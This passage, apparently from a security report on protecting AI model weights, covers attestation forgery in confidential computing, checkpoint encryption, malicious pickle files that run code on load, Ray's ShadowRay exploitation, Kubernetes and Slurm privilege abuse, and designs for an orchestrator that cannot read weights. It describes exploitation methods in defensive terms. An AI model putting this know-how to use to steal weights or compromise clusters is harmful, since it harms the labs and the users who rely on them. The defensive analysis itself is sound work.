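With the key, they could sign a report claiming that any program was running in a protected machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature meant to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor.

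The attack extends to NVIDIA GPUs even though nobody stole a GPU's key. A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The user relies on the CPU's report to know that the software passing on the GPU's report is trustworthy. After forging the CPU's report, the researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran the work without protection.

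NVIDIA's white paper lists stopping interposers on memory buses as a goal and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But the CPU has to protect the host's memory, and the CPU makers don't promise to protect it from interposers. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain out of scope, as were WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on older memory. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

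The most worrying version of this attack for a lab can be carried out from outside its data centre. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key and sign a report with the lab's approved measurements. If the attacker could reach a key service that accepted every genuine Intel processor, the service would then release the key to the weights. The lab can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of its own machines, a defense Chuang and colleagues recommend, and by keeping the key service off outside networks. The attacker would then have to get an interposer into one of those machines. Attestation helps the lab check what a machine is running, but the lab still has to guard the building.

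Software attacks matter too, because they need no physical access. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies from 2022 to 2026 that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections. One of the newest flaws exposes protected data through the performance counters of a neighbouring processor core. Intel and AMD can fix many of these flaws with updates, but a state may know of others. This is another reason to keep research code off the machine that runs the weight process.

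### Why training is harder than inference

An inference server decrypts the weights once and then only reads them. Training changes the weights at every step, so the process that holds them must write secrets as well as read them, and it needs keys to encrypt new checkpoints. Code outside that process can't check the weights against a known hash, because the correct values keep changing.

During training, gradients and optimizer state need the same protection as the weights, because they determine how the weights change. Someone with last week's checkpoint and every update since then can add the updates to the checkpoint to get today's model. The optimizer state can also be much larger than the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. At four bytes each, these averages add 8 TB to the example's 1 TB of weights, so storing both takes at least 113 H100s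 instead of 13.

GPUs exchange this material constantly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave connections between accelerators out of scope, but a training system has to secure those connections. The SL5 draft requires encryption on all of them. It also confines each Weight Enclave to one building, and anything too large for the outbound data limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this may rule out training across several sites. They mention carrying gradients between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

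A run on 16,000 GPUs, with eight per server, has 2,000 hosts that must each attest and receive keys. Machines fail regularly in runs of this size, and each replacement must attest before it can join. The key service must therefore stay available throughout. If it were kept offline between uses, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for risky models, the run would have to stop until someone turned the service on.

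Every host is also another machine that an attacker could compromise. The key service could limit the damage by giving each host a key for only its own slice of the weights. If the weights and optimizer state were spread evenly over 15 hosts, one host's key would decrypt about 7% of the model. However, many training systems send each GPU the slices it lacks during every step, so an attacker who controlled one host could collect the whole model from its memory as the slices arrived, without the other keys.

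Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to protect a model before it is ready to serve. A lab can train on ordinary but hardened servers and destroy the plaintext copy as soon as it has encrypted the result, or it can do all the training inside protected hardware. The first is feasible now, but it exposes the weights to the host for the whole training run, which can last months. The second fits SL5 better, but neither their paper nor the SL5 draft contains a working design for it.

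## Saving and loading checkpoints

Even a training run inside protected hardware has to copy its weights out regularly, because a machine failure could otherwise destroy months of work. The code and credentials that handle these checkpoints can expose every weight. A malicious checkpoint can also run code in the process that loads it.

### From GPU memory to remote storage

Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, saves checkpoints on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs. Each training process saves its own part of the model, called a shard:

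1. The processes agree on who saves what, so that no two of them save the same data.
2. Each process copies its shard from GPU memory to host memory. Training continues while the remaining steps run in the background.
3. Helper processes turn the tensors into files in shared memory, a part of host memory that programs can use like a folder.
4. Upload threads send the files to a distributed file system. Users who are only debugging may save to a local disk instead.

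A separate metadata file records which file holds which part of each tensor. Unless a lab adds encryption, plaintext weights appear in all of these places:

| Place | Code that can read the weights there | Access an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory | Training process and its imported packages, GPU driver | Code in the process, or control of the driver |
| Host memory | The same process, operating-system kernel | The job's user account, or root |
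| Shared memory | Helper processes, upload code | The job's user account, or root |
| Local disk | Any program allowed to open the files, even after the job ends | File permissions, or the disk itself |
| Remote store | Storage servers, evaluation jobs, later training jobs | A storage credential |

The storage credential is the easiest of these to misuse, because it works without access to the training machines. ByteDance reads a single checkpoint file at 2–3 GB/s, so a thief with similar access could copy 500 GB in about three to four minutes. ByteDance also keeps all its checkpoints so that engineers can trace problems. Encryption by the storage system wouldn't help much, because the system normally decrypts files for anyone with a valid credential.

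If the weight process encrypted each shard before writing it to shared memory, the upload code and the storage system would handle only ciphertext.

### Resharding and evaluation copies

To load a checkpoint, each process reads the metadata file, works out which saved pieces it needs, downloads them to shared memory and copies the tensors to its GPU. GPUs that need the same data can pass it to one another instead of each downloading it.

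The number of GPUs often changes between saving and loading, so the system has to divide the model again, which is called resharding. If eight GPUs saved a tensor in equal parts and six GPUs load it, the first GPU needs all of the first part and a third of the second. Giving each host a key for only its own shard therefore fails once the model is resharded. Encrypting shards in blocks of perhaps 16 MB also makes sense, because a GPU can then fetch and check part of a shard without decrypting all of it.

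Over six months, ByteDance's platform resharded checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model to another training stage and 19,844 times to evaluate one. Engineers used to run separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result, which left another copy of the weights in storage. ByteCheckpoint reshards during loading, so it doesn't need the extra copy. Wan and colleagues did this for speed, but it also leaves fewer copies to protect.

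More than half of the resharding was for evaluation, which needs the weights but not the optimizer state. ByteCheckpoint stores the two in separate files, so a lab could give evaluation servers only the keys to the model files. Those servers should also run a weight process, with the evaluation code outside it.

### New weights in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, inference servers generate answers, and a trainer uses scores for those answers to update the weights. The inference servers then need the new weights, possibly after every step. Transferring them through storage would be slow, so newer systems send them from GPU to GPU.

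*fabric-lib* (2025) describes transferring a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. Existing frameworks can take tens to hundreds of seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that also uses RDMA between GPUs, without copying the weights to host memory or remote storage. Without those copies, several rows of the table above no longer apply.

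Much of the work can be done outside the weight boundary. *WeightBridge* (2026) divides a transfer into finding how each side arranges its weights, planning which worker sends what, and coordinating when the workers pause. Planning requires the tensors' names, shapes and locations. Only the transfer itself, including the GPU kernels that convert from the training format to the inference format, has to handle the weights.

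A malicious plan could still send weights to the wrong machine. The weight processes should therefore accept plans that refer to tensors and servers by name, and look up the memory addresses themselves. This matters especially for fabric-lib, because its trainers write directly into the inference GPUs' memory, and no software on the receiving servers detects the writes or checks the data as it arrives.

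Encryption is also harder at this speed. Encrypting a 1 TB copy in 1.3 seconds would take about 385 processor cores at 2 GB/s each, and the data would have to pass through host memory. Network cards that encrypt traffic themselves look more practical.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) instead sends only the weights that changed, which reduces the data sent by a factor of up to about 100 without changing the result. At that ratio, a 1 TB update shrinks to 10 GB, which takes little compute to encrypt. But a thief who already has an old checkpoint would need only 10 GB for each new version, so a limit on outgoing data that prevents theft of the full weights may not prevent theft of these updates.

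### Why loading a pickle file can run code

PyTorch traditionally saves checkpoints in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a small program that Python runs on a simple virtual machine to rebuild the saved object. Some of the program's instructions import and call Python functions, because some objects need special steps to rebuild. A class can specify such a function and its arguments in a method called `__reduce__`, and pickle writes both into the file.

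An attacker can specify `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands. Loading the file then works like this:

1. The first instruction imports `os.system`.
2. The next one supplies a text, such as a command that downloads and starts a malicious program.
3. A third calls the function with that text.

The command runs during loading, so it's too late to inspect the model afterwards.

PyTorch's `weights_only` option limits checkpoint files to a short list of permitted functions and classes. It has been the default since version 2.6, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, which let a file run code even with the option on, although PyTorch's documentation had called the option safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

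Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records another flaw, published in January 2026 and fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader could corrupt memory by applying a dictionary instruction to objects that were not dictionaries. It also did not check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file.

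*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, April 2026) explains how to exploit a size mismatch of this kind. The file declares a large tensor but contains very little data. PyTorch allocates a small buffer, then creates a tensor that extends far past its end, so operations on the tensor can read and write neighbouring memory. Cherny reported this in December 2025, and PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope. Version 2.10.0 probably fixes it, since Cherny's description matches that of a flaw fixed in that release.

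In a process that holds the weights, an attacker could steal them just by reading neighbouring memory. The attacker could load a small malicious checkpoint with an oversized tensor, which might contain pieces of the protected weights, and ask for a result computed from that tensor.

### PickleBall

The `weights_only` option also blocks some harmless files. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function or class that the option doesn't permit. Some libraries therefore turn the option off.

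PickleBall generates a list of permissions for each library by analysing the library's source code. It starts with the model class the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise it permits the class itself, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes in the same way. The list separates what a file may import from what it may call, and includes far fewer items that may be called.

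When a model file tries to import something that PickleBall's analysis did not allow, PickleBall substitutes an empty object and stops the program only if something uses that object. Models can therefore load even if they contain leftover training records that the analysis missed.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with `weights_only` and two scanners, which look for functions known to be dangerous:

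| Tool | Honest models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |
| `weights_only` | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 |

PickleBall added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. It blocked all 84 malicious files, but this is weaker evidence of security than it looks because none were designed to get around PickleBall. Of these files, 82 came from collections of known malware, and the researchers wrote the other two to fool scanners. PickleBall's lists typically permit about 61 functions, and Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine these into an attack. PickleBall also trusts the library's own code, so it isn't designed to stop memory errors like those in PyTorch's loader.

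PickleBall is useful for people who have to load strangers' pickle files. A lab chooses the format of its own checkpoints, so it can ban pickle inside the weight boundary. It could convert outside models in a sandbox that holds no protected weights. It would need to convert its own old pickle checkpoints on a separate isolated machine, since conversion exposes their weights to the converter.

### Models that come with code

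Some models need their own Python code because they use a new architecture that standard libraries don't support. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found roughly 45,000 repositories with such code. Of these, 36,697 were on Hugging Face, where they made up 1.74% of all repositories. The study also traced which code could run during loading and found 67,009 such Python files. Scanners that Hugging Face uses, including ModelScan, reported nothing in this code because they mainly inspect the saved model data.

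Most of the 45,000 repositories are probably harmless. The static-analysis tool Bandit found weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, and more than three quarters of its findings were ordinary `assert` statements. But someone could add malicious code to any of these repositories later.

Users normally have to agree before such code runs, but this safeguard has failed in several libraries. Cherny found that NVIDIA's NeMo gave permission automatically for some imports. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in an image-generation library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder case where a library saved the code to disk before asking the user but didn't run it.

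A lab has little reason to load a stranger's model next to its own weights, so an attacker is more likely to replace one of the lab's checkpoints in storage, or to take over research code and make it request a malicious file. Messages between servers carry a similar risk. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes a critical flaw in a cache used with inference servers. The cache loaded messages unsafely, which let an attacker run code without logging in. Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw.

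### What safetensors fixes

Safetensors is a file format that Hugging Face released in 2022 to replace pickle for model weights. A file has a header listing each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a correct loader does not run any code from the file.

The loader still has to check the header, which is much easier than checking a pickle program. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers should take up 33,554,432 bytes, and a loader that accepts a different size could read the wrong memory.

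Other errors appear only when the model uses the loaded values. Keys's *AI Security at Scale* describes files that load correctly but contain combinations of values that the C++, CUDA or Triton code wasn't written to handle. In one case, values from a checkpoint made a Triton kernel in GPTQModel, a tool for compressing models, read outside its GPU buffer. For example, a compressed model might contain 128 scale factors and an index of 5,000. The header would be valid, but the kernel could read whatever lies beyond the scale factors in memory, possibly another model's weights.

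A weight process should therefore check such indices as well as the header, and apply the GPU bounds checks described earlier to code that uses imported tensors. Safetensors also doesn't describe how to run a model, so it doesn't remove the need for custom code.

### Saving and loading by name

Research code needs to decide when to save a checkpoint and which one to load, but it doesn't need the file. It could send the weight process a request such as `save("run-17")`:

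1. The weight process finishes the current training step, and each host copies its shard from the GPUs to host memory inside the boundary.
2. Each host creates a random key for its shard, encrypts the shard in blocks, and encrypts that key with a master key.
3. A program outside the boundary uploads the ciphertext. It has the storage credential but no decryption keys.
4. The weight process signs a manifest, which lists the run, the training step, and the hash and encrypted key of every shard.
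5. It returns an identifier to the research code, such as a 32-byte hash of the manifest.

To load the checkpoint, the research code sends back the identifier. The weight process checks the manifest's hash and signature, gets its keys after attestation, and verifies each block while decrypting it. It should treat names like "run-17" only as labels, because using them as file paths could let an attacker overwrite other files.

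Research code may also need to import weight files from outside, such as those of an openly available model. A separate sandbox can parse these files, and the weight process should accept only plain tensors with the expected names and shapes.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) introduces an encrypted version of safetensors that could serve as part of this design. The format gives each tensor its own key, encrypts those keys with a master key and signs the header. The header stays readable, which reveals the model's architecture but lets software find a tensor without decrypting the whole file. The format adds about 0.25 KB per tensor.

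CryptoTensors protects only the checkpoint file. It decrypts the weights into ordinary Python objects, so a lab would still have to keep research code out of the process that loads them. Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the most sensitive tensors to save time. For a valuable model, it would be better to encrypt all of them, because doing so takes little time.

### Seven seconds of encryption

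A checkpoint for resuming a training run with two-byte weights commonly holds those weights, a more precise four-byte copy of each, and Adam's two averages at four bytes each. That is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for one trillion parameters. If the checkpoint is split evenly across 1,000 hosts, each host has to encrypt 14 GB, which takes seven seconds on one processor core at 2 GB/s.

Measurements of AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, suggest that 2 GB/s is a cautious estimate. The first two rows below are for 16 KB messages and come from *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a change to BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library. The other two come from Zhu and colleagues' test with a 300 MiB tensor.

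| Measurement | Speed | Time for 14 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New BoringSSL code, Intel Sapphire Rapids | 12.7 GB/s | 1.1 s |
| Older BoringSSL code, AMD Zen 4 | 4.2 GB/s | 3.3 s |
| CryptoTensors, encryption only | 6.8 GB/s | 2.1 s |
| CryptoTensors, including an extra memory copy | 1.46 GB/s | 9.6 s |

Careless copying can therefore take longer than the encryption itself. Training doesn't have to wait for either, because both can run in the background like the rest of ByteCheckpoint's save. Uploading 14 GB at ByteDance's top speed of 3 GB/s per file would take almost five seconds, and two cores could encrypt it faster than that. In ByteDance's earlier jobs, saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs took 200 seconds on average.

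Loading is harder to overlap with computation, because the GPUs can't start until they have the weights. In Zhu and colleagues' test, vLLM took 112 seconds to load an encrypted 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.6 seconds for the unencrypted file. But decryption accounted for only about 14% of the loading time for one large tensor they examined, and most of the rest was spent copying data and converting it for Python. A loader that decrypts each block while the next one downloads should be much faster.

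### Rollback, new keys and crashes

An attacker who can write to storage might replace the newest checkpoint with an older one. The weight process would accept the older checkpoint because its manifest still has a valid signature. This could undo weeks of training or bring back a version from before the lab removed a dangerous behaviour.

If the research code requests an exact identifier, the attacker can't substitute another checkpoint, because that checkpoint's manifest would have a different hash. If the code requests "the latest", the weight process needs a record of the newest identifier that the storage system can't change, for example one kept in the key service. Researchers sometimes need to return to an older checkpoint, so the weight process can't forbid it, but it could require separate approval before anyone uses an old version to serve customers.

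Changing the master key takes little computation, because the weight process only has to decrypt and re-encrypt the shard keys, which total 32 KB for 1,000 shards. The lab then has to destroy the old master key, because an attacker may have copied the old manifest. If the shard keys themselves may have leaked, the lab has to re-encrypt all 14 TB, which takes about four core-hours at 2 GB/s and doesn't protect ciphertext the attacker has already copied.

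Destroying a checkpoint's keys also makes every encrypted copy of it unreadable, including any that people have forgotten about. But losing the master key by accident would make every checkpoint from the training run unreadable, so the lab needs well-protected backups of that key.

If a host fails during a save, some shards will be missing. The weight process should therefore sign the manifest only after every upload has finished, and resume from the last complete checkpoint. It should also create new shard keys for every save. AES-GCM becomes insecure if a program uses the same key and starting value for two different blocks, which could happen if a restarted host reset its counter.

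A crash can also leave plaintext behind. Linux may save a crashed program's memory to disk for debugging, and for a weight process that file could contain weights, so the lab has to turn this feature off on machines that run weight processes. Files in shared memory also outlast the process that created them, which is another reason to encrypt shards before writing them there.

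## Ray, Kubernetes and other job orchestrators

On a large cluster, an orchestrator decides which machine runs each program, including the weight process. It accepts a job, which is code plus a description of the hardware the code needs. It then finds machines with free GPUs, starts the code there, gives it credentials such as a password for the checkpoint store, and restarts it after a crash.

An orchestrator never needs to read the weights, but its tasks give it power over the jobs it runs. It can substitute different code when it starts a job, or in the middle of a run by restarting the job. It can also place a job on a machine that an attacker already controls, and it can usually read the credentials it hands out. In an ordinary cluster, the orchestrator is therefore in the trusted computing base of every job.

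### How Ray runs a job

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs on many machines, developed mainly by the company Anyscale. Ray's *Key Concepts* describes a cluster as one head node plus any number of worker nodes. A typical job goes through these steps:

1. A researcher sends a command such as `python train.py` to the job interface on the head node, which by default shares port 8265 with Ray's web dashboard.
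2. The head node runs the script. Ray converts the functions that should run elsewhere into bytes with cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle, and stores them in a database on the head node called the Global Control Service.
3. Each node has one raylet, a background process that allocates the node's processors and GPUs. The raylet assigns the function to a worker process, which downloads the function's definition from the head node and runs it, as DaoCloud, a cloud software company, explains.
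4. The worker puts large results in the node's object store. godaai's *Ray Cluster* describes this as shared memory, and the stores on all the nodes together form one distributed store.

An attacker who controls the head node of a Ray cluster can replace a function's definition, and the next worker to download it will run the replacement. If that worker holds the model, the attacker's code can read the weights. A job that passes weights through Ray's object store also leaves a plaintext copy in shared memory, outside the process that loaded them.

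According to Ray's security documentation, Ray runs whatever code it receives, doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another, and relies on the network around it for security. Its developers recommend separate clusters for jobs that need isolation.

### ShadowRay

For years, Ray's job interface had no authentication, so anyone who could connect to port 8265 could run any command on the cluster. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) was among those who reported this as a vulnerability, now known as CVE-2023-48022. Researchers reported four other flaws at about the same time, and Anyscale fixed those.

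Anyscale refused to call Ray's missing authentication a vulnerability, or even a bug. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray exists to run code sent from other machines, so someone who can reach the dashboard gains nothing by exploiting it. Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and made users responsible for keeping untrusted machines away. It had left authentication out because it feared that users would trust it too much, but promised to add it in a future release.

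This position is consistent, and the documentation stated the assumption, but many users didn't know about it. Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found that common deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network interface. Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the job interface. Many vulnerability scanners also skip disputed entries, so they didn't warn anyone.

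Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting the missing authentication since at least September 2023. It found hundreds of compromised clusters and mentioned thousands of compromised servers. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts that month, so the scale is unclear.

The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners. They also copied password hashes. The machines they controlled held database passwords, private SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and several cloud providers. Some of the Hugging Face tokens could be used to overwrite a company's published models.

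Anyscale attributed the attacks to misconfigured clusters and released a tool that checks for open ports, but the problem still grew. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign that Oligo discovered in November 2025, when more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Some of those servers were decoys set up by researchers, and only some were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

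The attackers in the second campaign used Ray much as a researcher would. They submitted a job that listed all the nodes in the cluster, then used Ray's scheduling options to run their program on each one. When a program failed, they read the error message in Ray's job log and sent a corrected version. Their mining programs used GPUs while Ray's dashboard reported 0% GPU use. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes.

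Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had copied credentials for a production database. Some machines also held model weights in pickle files, and one had access to a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have taken these models, but the researchers don't show that they did. Criminals looking for computing power may not have wanted the models, but a state looking for weights would have had the same access.

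### What Ray's authentication covers

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication, which was off by default. With it on, all of a cluster's components share one secret token and reject network requests without it (Saglam, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, 2025). OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) reports that the CVE Program, which catalogues software flaws, withdrew an entry that described this default as a vulnerability, partly because it didn't count as one under Anyscale's security model.

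The same release fixed a flaw that shows why a private network isn't enough to protect Ray. Ray tried to block requests from web browsers by checking whether a header began with "Mozilla", but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes how a malicious page could combine a changed header with a trick that makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray service as the same site. A developer only had to visit the page for it to run commands on their machine. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers could also use the flaw to reach other Ray servers on the network. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as actively exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

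According to Ray's token guide, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for most single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. Version 2.59 came out in October 2026. Download statistics in pepy.tech's *ray* from later that month show that the eight most popular versions, with more than half of the quarter's downloads, all support tokens but leave them off by default.

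Tokens keep out strangers who can reach the port, which would have stopped the ShadowRay attacks. They do much less against hostile code that is already running as a job:

- Every node and client has the same token, which never expires. Ray stores it in plaintext and sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.
- On Kubernetes, the software that manages Ray puts the token in an environment variable, which any package in the Python process can read.
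- Connections to the object store from the same node don't need the token.
- Developers have to add the token check by hand to each new web service in Ray, according to *Token Authentication*, Ray's design document, so a forgotten check would leave a gap.

Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026) describes improvements for Ray clusters on Kubernetes that let users log in with their own identities instead of a shared token and let operators block network traffic into and out of a cluster. But permission to submit work applies to the whole cluster, and the network rules don't block traffic within it. A poisoned package in one experiment can still attack every other job in the cluster, so the weight process shouldn't run in the same Ray cluster as research code.

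### Privileges in Kubernetes and Slurm

Separate Ray clusters often run on the same Kubernetes cluster. Among the systems compromised in the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo found one where the program that manages Ray had administrator rights over Kubernetes. Anyone who took over that program could have reached jobs unrelated to Ray.

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. A central API server records which pods should exist, a scheduler assigns them to machines, and a node agent called the kubelet starts them. Slurm, which is common on research supercomputers, has a central controller and a node agent called slurmd. Several privileges in these systems could give an attacker the weights:

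| Privilege | System | What an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node agent running as root | Both | Read the memory and files of every ordinary job on the machine |
| GPU device plugin, often running as root | Kubernetes | Add device files and host folders to other jobs' containers |
| Service-account token, which pods receive by default | Kubernetes | Call the API server with that account's rights |
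| Right to create pods | Kubernetes | Use secrets and service accounts that belong to other jobs in the same namespace |
| Right to create privileged pods | Kubernetes | Mount the host's whole disk and become root on the machine |
| Shared authentication key | Slurm | Forge requests from any user, including root |
| Scripts that run as root before and after each job | Slurm | Run code on every machine, if the attacker can edit the scripts |
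| Root on a machine with a shared file system | Both | Often, read other users' checkpoints by pretending to be them |

The right to create pods is probably the most dangerous in practice, because researchers and automated systems need it for everyday work, as do most AI agents that launch their own experiments. Kubernetes can refuse privileged pods, but an administrator has to enable this restriction. Even an unprivileged pod could take over the host through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws described earlier, if its creator could choose the image.

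Many Slurm clusters authenticate requests with MUNGE, which uses the same secret key on every machine. An attacker who becomes root on one machine can read that key and impersonate any user on the others. Shared file systems often have a similar weakness, because the storage server accepts whatever user ID the client machine reports. The server may refuse requests from root, but the attacker can switch to the ID of the user who owns the checkpoints.

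The Kubernetes scheduler has fewer rights than the API server. It can assign pods to machines and remove them to make room for others, but it normally can't read their secrets. But the kubelet on each machine can read the secrets of pods assigned to that machine. An attacker who controls the scheduler and one unimportant machine can therefore send a new pod to that machine and collect the pod's storage password there.

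### ShadowMQ and messages between serving processes

After an orchestrator starts a serving job, the job's processes send one another instructions. In November 2025, Oligo's researchers described a group of flaws, which they named ShadowMQ, in how some software handles these messages. The affected software used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and called a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. As with a malicious checkpoint, an attacker who could send a process a message could run code in it.

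Oligo's researchers first found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They later found the same pattern in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code between some of these projects, and a vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM. Meta switched to a safer message format, and NVIDIA added a check that messages come from a process with a shared key. When Oligo published its findings, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

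In vLLM, the flaw affected models run across several machines using an older version of the engine. The secondary machines unpickled whatever the primary sent, so an attacker who took over the primary could take over all of them. vLLM's developers had already made a newer engine the default and decided not to fix the old one.

This weakens the separation in vLLM's process layout. The API server and engine core don't load weights, but that provides little protection if a GPU worker runs code from their messages. A shared key doesn't help when the attacker has taken over a process that holds it. The weight process should check every message and accept only those with a fixed list of fields and simple values such as numbers and text. Ray also uses cloudpickle for messages between processes, which is another reason not to run the weight process as a Ray worker.

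### An orchestrator that can't read the weights

An orchestrator needs to know how many GPUs a job requires and whether it is still running. It doesn't need to choose the job's code or handle its keys. A lab can limit it to the first role by adding two trusted components, a signing service and a small launcher on each machine in the weight process's pool:

1. The signing service approves a job description that contains a hash of the program image, the exact command, the checkpoint's identifier, the number of machines and an expiry date. It signs the description.
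2. The orchestrator receives the signed description and decides when and where to run the job.
3. The launcher on the chosen machine checks the signature, downloads the image and compares its hash with the approved one. If anything differs, it refuses to start the job.
4. The machine attests, and the key service gives the checkpoint's key directly to the job, as described earlier. The key never passes through the orchestrator in readable form.
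5. The job reports only a status to the orchestrator, such as running, finished or failed.

The launcher has no command for opening a shell, attaching a debugger or mounting a folder that isn't in the signed description. The orchestrator's storage password gives access only to ciphertext. Machines that run the weight process shouldn't run a kubelet or slurmd as root, because a root node agent could bypass the launcher and read the job's memory. A lab that gives the weight process whole servers doesn't need a GPU device plugin on them either.

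Confidential Containers, an open-source project, instead keeps the Kubernetes kubelet on the host and runs the job in a confidential virtual machine. An agent inside the virtual machine downloads the image and enforces a policy that can forbid the host from opening a shell in the container. The virtual machine's attestation covers the policy, so the key service can refuse a job if someone has weakened its policy. This approach is easier to fit into an existing cluster, but its protection against the host depends on the processor's confidential mode, which has the weaknesses that TEE.fail demonstrated.

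The signing service shouldn't automatically approve whatever researchers submit. With the generic weight process described earlier, it needs to review a new image only when the code for that process changes, perhaps every few weeks.

When a job spans several machines, its parts get one another's network addresses from the orchestrator. In the running example, a compromised orchestrator could give one of the two GPU servers an address the attacker controls instead of its partner's. The server would then send its slice of the weights there. To prevent this, the key service can give each attested machine a certificate that names the signed job, and the machines can refuse to exchange data with any peer that lacks one.

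An attacker can also use restarts to get around output limits. Suppose the weight process may return at most 1 GB per run and resets its count whenever it starts. An attacker who controls both the research code and the orchestrator could restart it 500 times and collect 500 GB, enough for a usable copy of the model. The limit has to apply to the signed job, or better still to the model, and something that the orchestrator can't restart has to keep the count. The key service is well suited to this, and it should also refuse to give keys to two copies of the same job at once.

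These changes make operations harder. When a job fails, an engineer can't open a shell in it, and detailed logs could contain weights. The weight process can return error codes from a fixed list, but these won't explain every failure, so engineers would have to reproduce many bugs outside the boundary with a small model or random weights.

### A compromised scheduler before and after the change

Suppose an attacker gains full control of the orchestrator while the trillion-parameter model is training on two servers with eight GPUs each. The data loader and the research code run on other machines.

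In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, the attacker reads the password for the checkpoint store from the API server and can copy the weights within minutes. If the newest weights aren't in a checkpoint yet, the attacker starts a privileged pod on one of the GPU servers and reads the training process's memory. The attacker could also change the job's container image so that the job sends out its weights after the next restart.

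With signed jobs, the same password gives access only to encrypted files. The GPU servers don't accept the privileged pod, because they run only the launcher, and the launcher rejects the changed image. But the attacker still controls the orchestrator for the research machines, so they can take over the research code and use it to send requests to the weight process.

| Target | Ordinary cluster | Signed jobs, with keys only for attested jobs |
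| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in memory | Can read and alter | No direct access |
| Checkpoints | Can read, alter and delete | Can read and delete ciphertext; the weight process detects changes |
| Program that holds the weights | Can replace at a restart | Can only prevent it from starting |
| Research code and training data | Can read and alter | Can read and alter |
| Losses and other permitted outputs | Can read and alter | Can read and alter after they leave the weight process |
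| Requests to the weight process | Can send any | Can send any that pass its checks and limits |
| Job names, sizes and running times | Can read | Can read |
| Timing of jobs | Can delay or stop | Can delay or stop |

The attacker can still do a lot of damage. Stopping the job shortly before each checkpoint would prevent the training run from making progress, although engineers would soon notice. Altering the training data is harder to detect and could give the model a hidden behaviour. The lab can use storage that doesn't allow anyone to delete or overwrite files for a set period.

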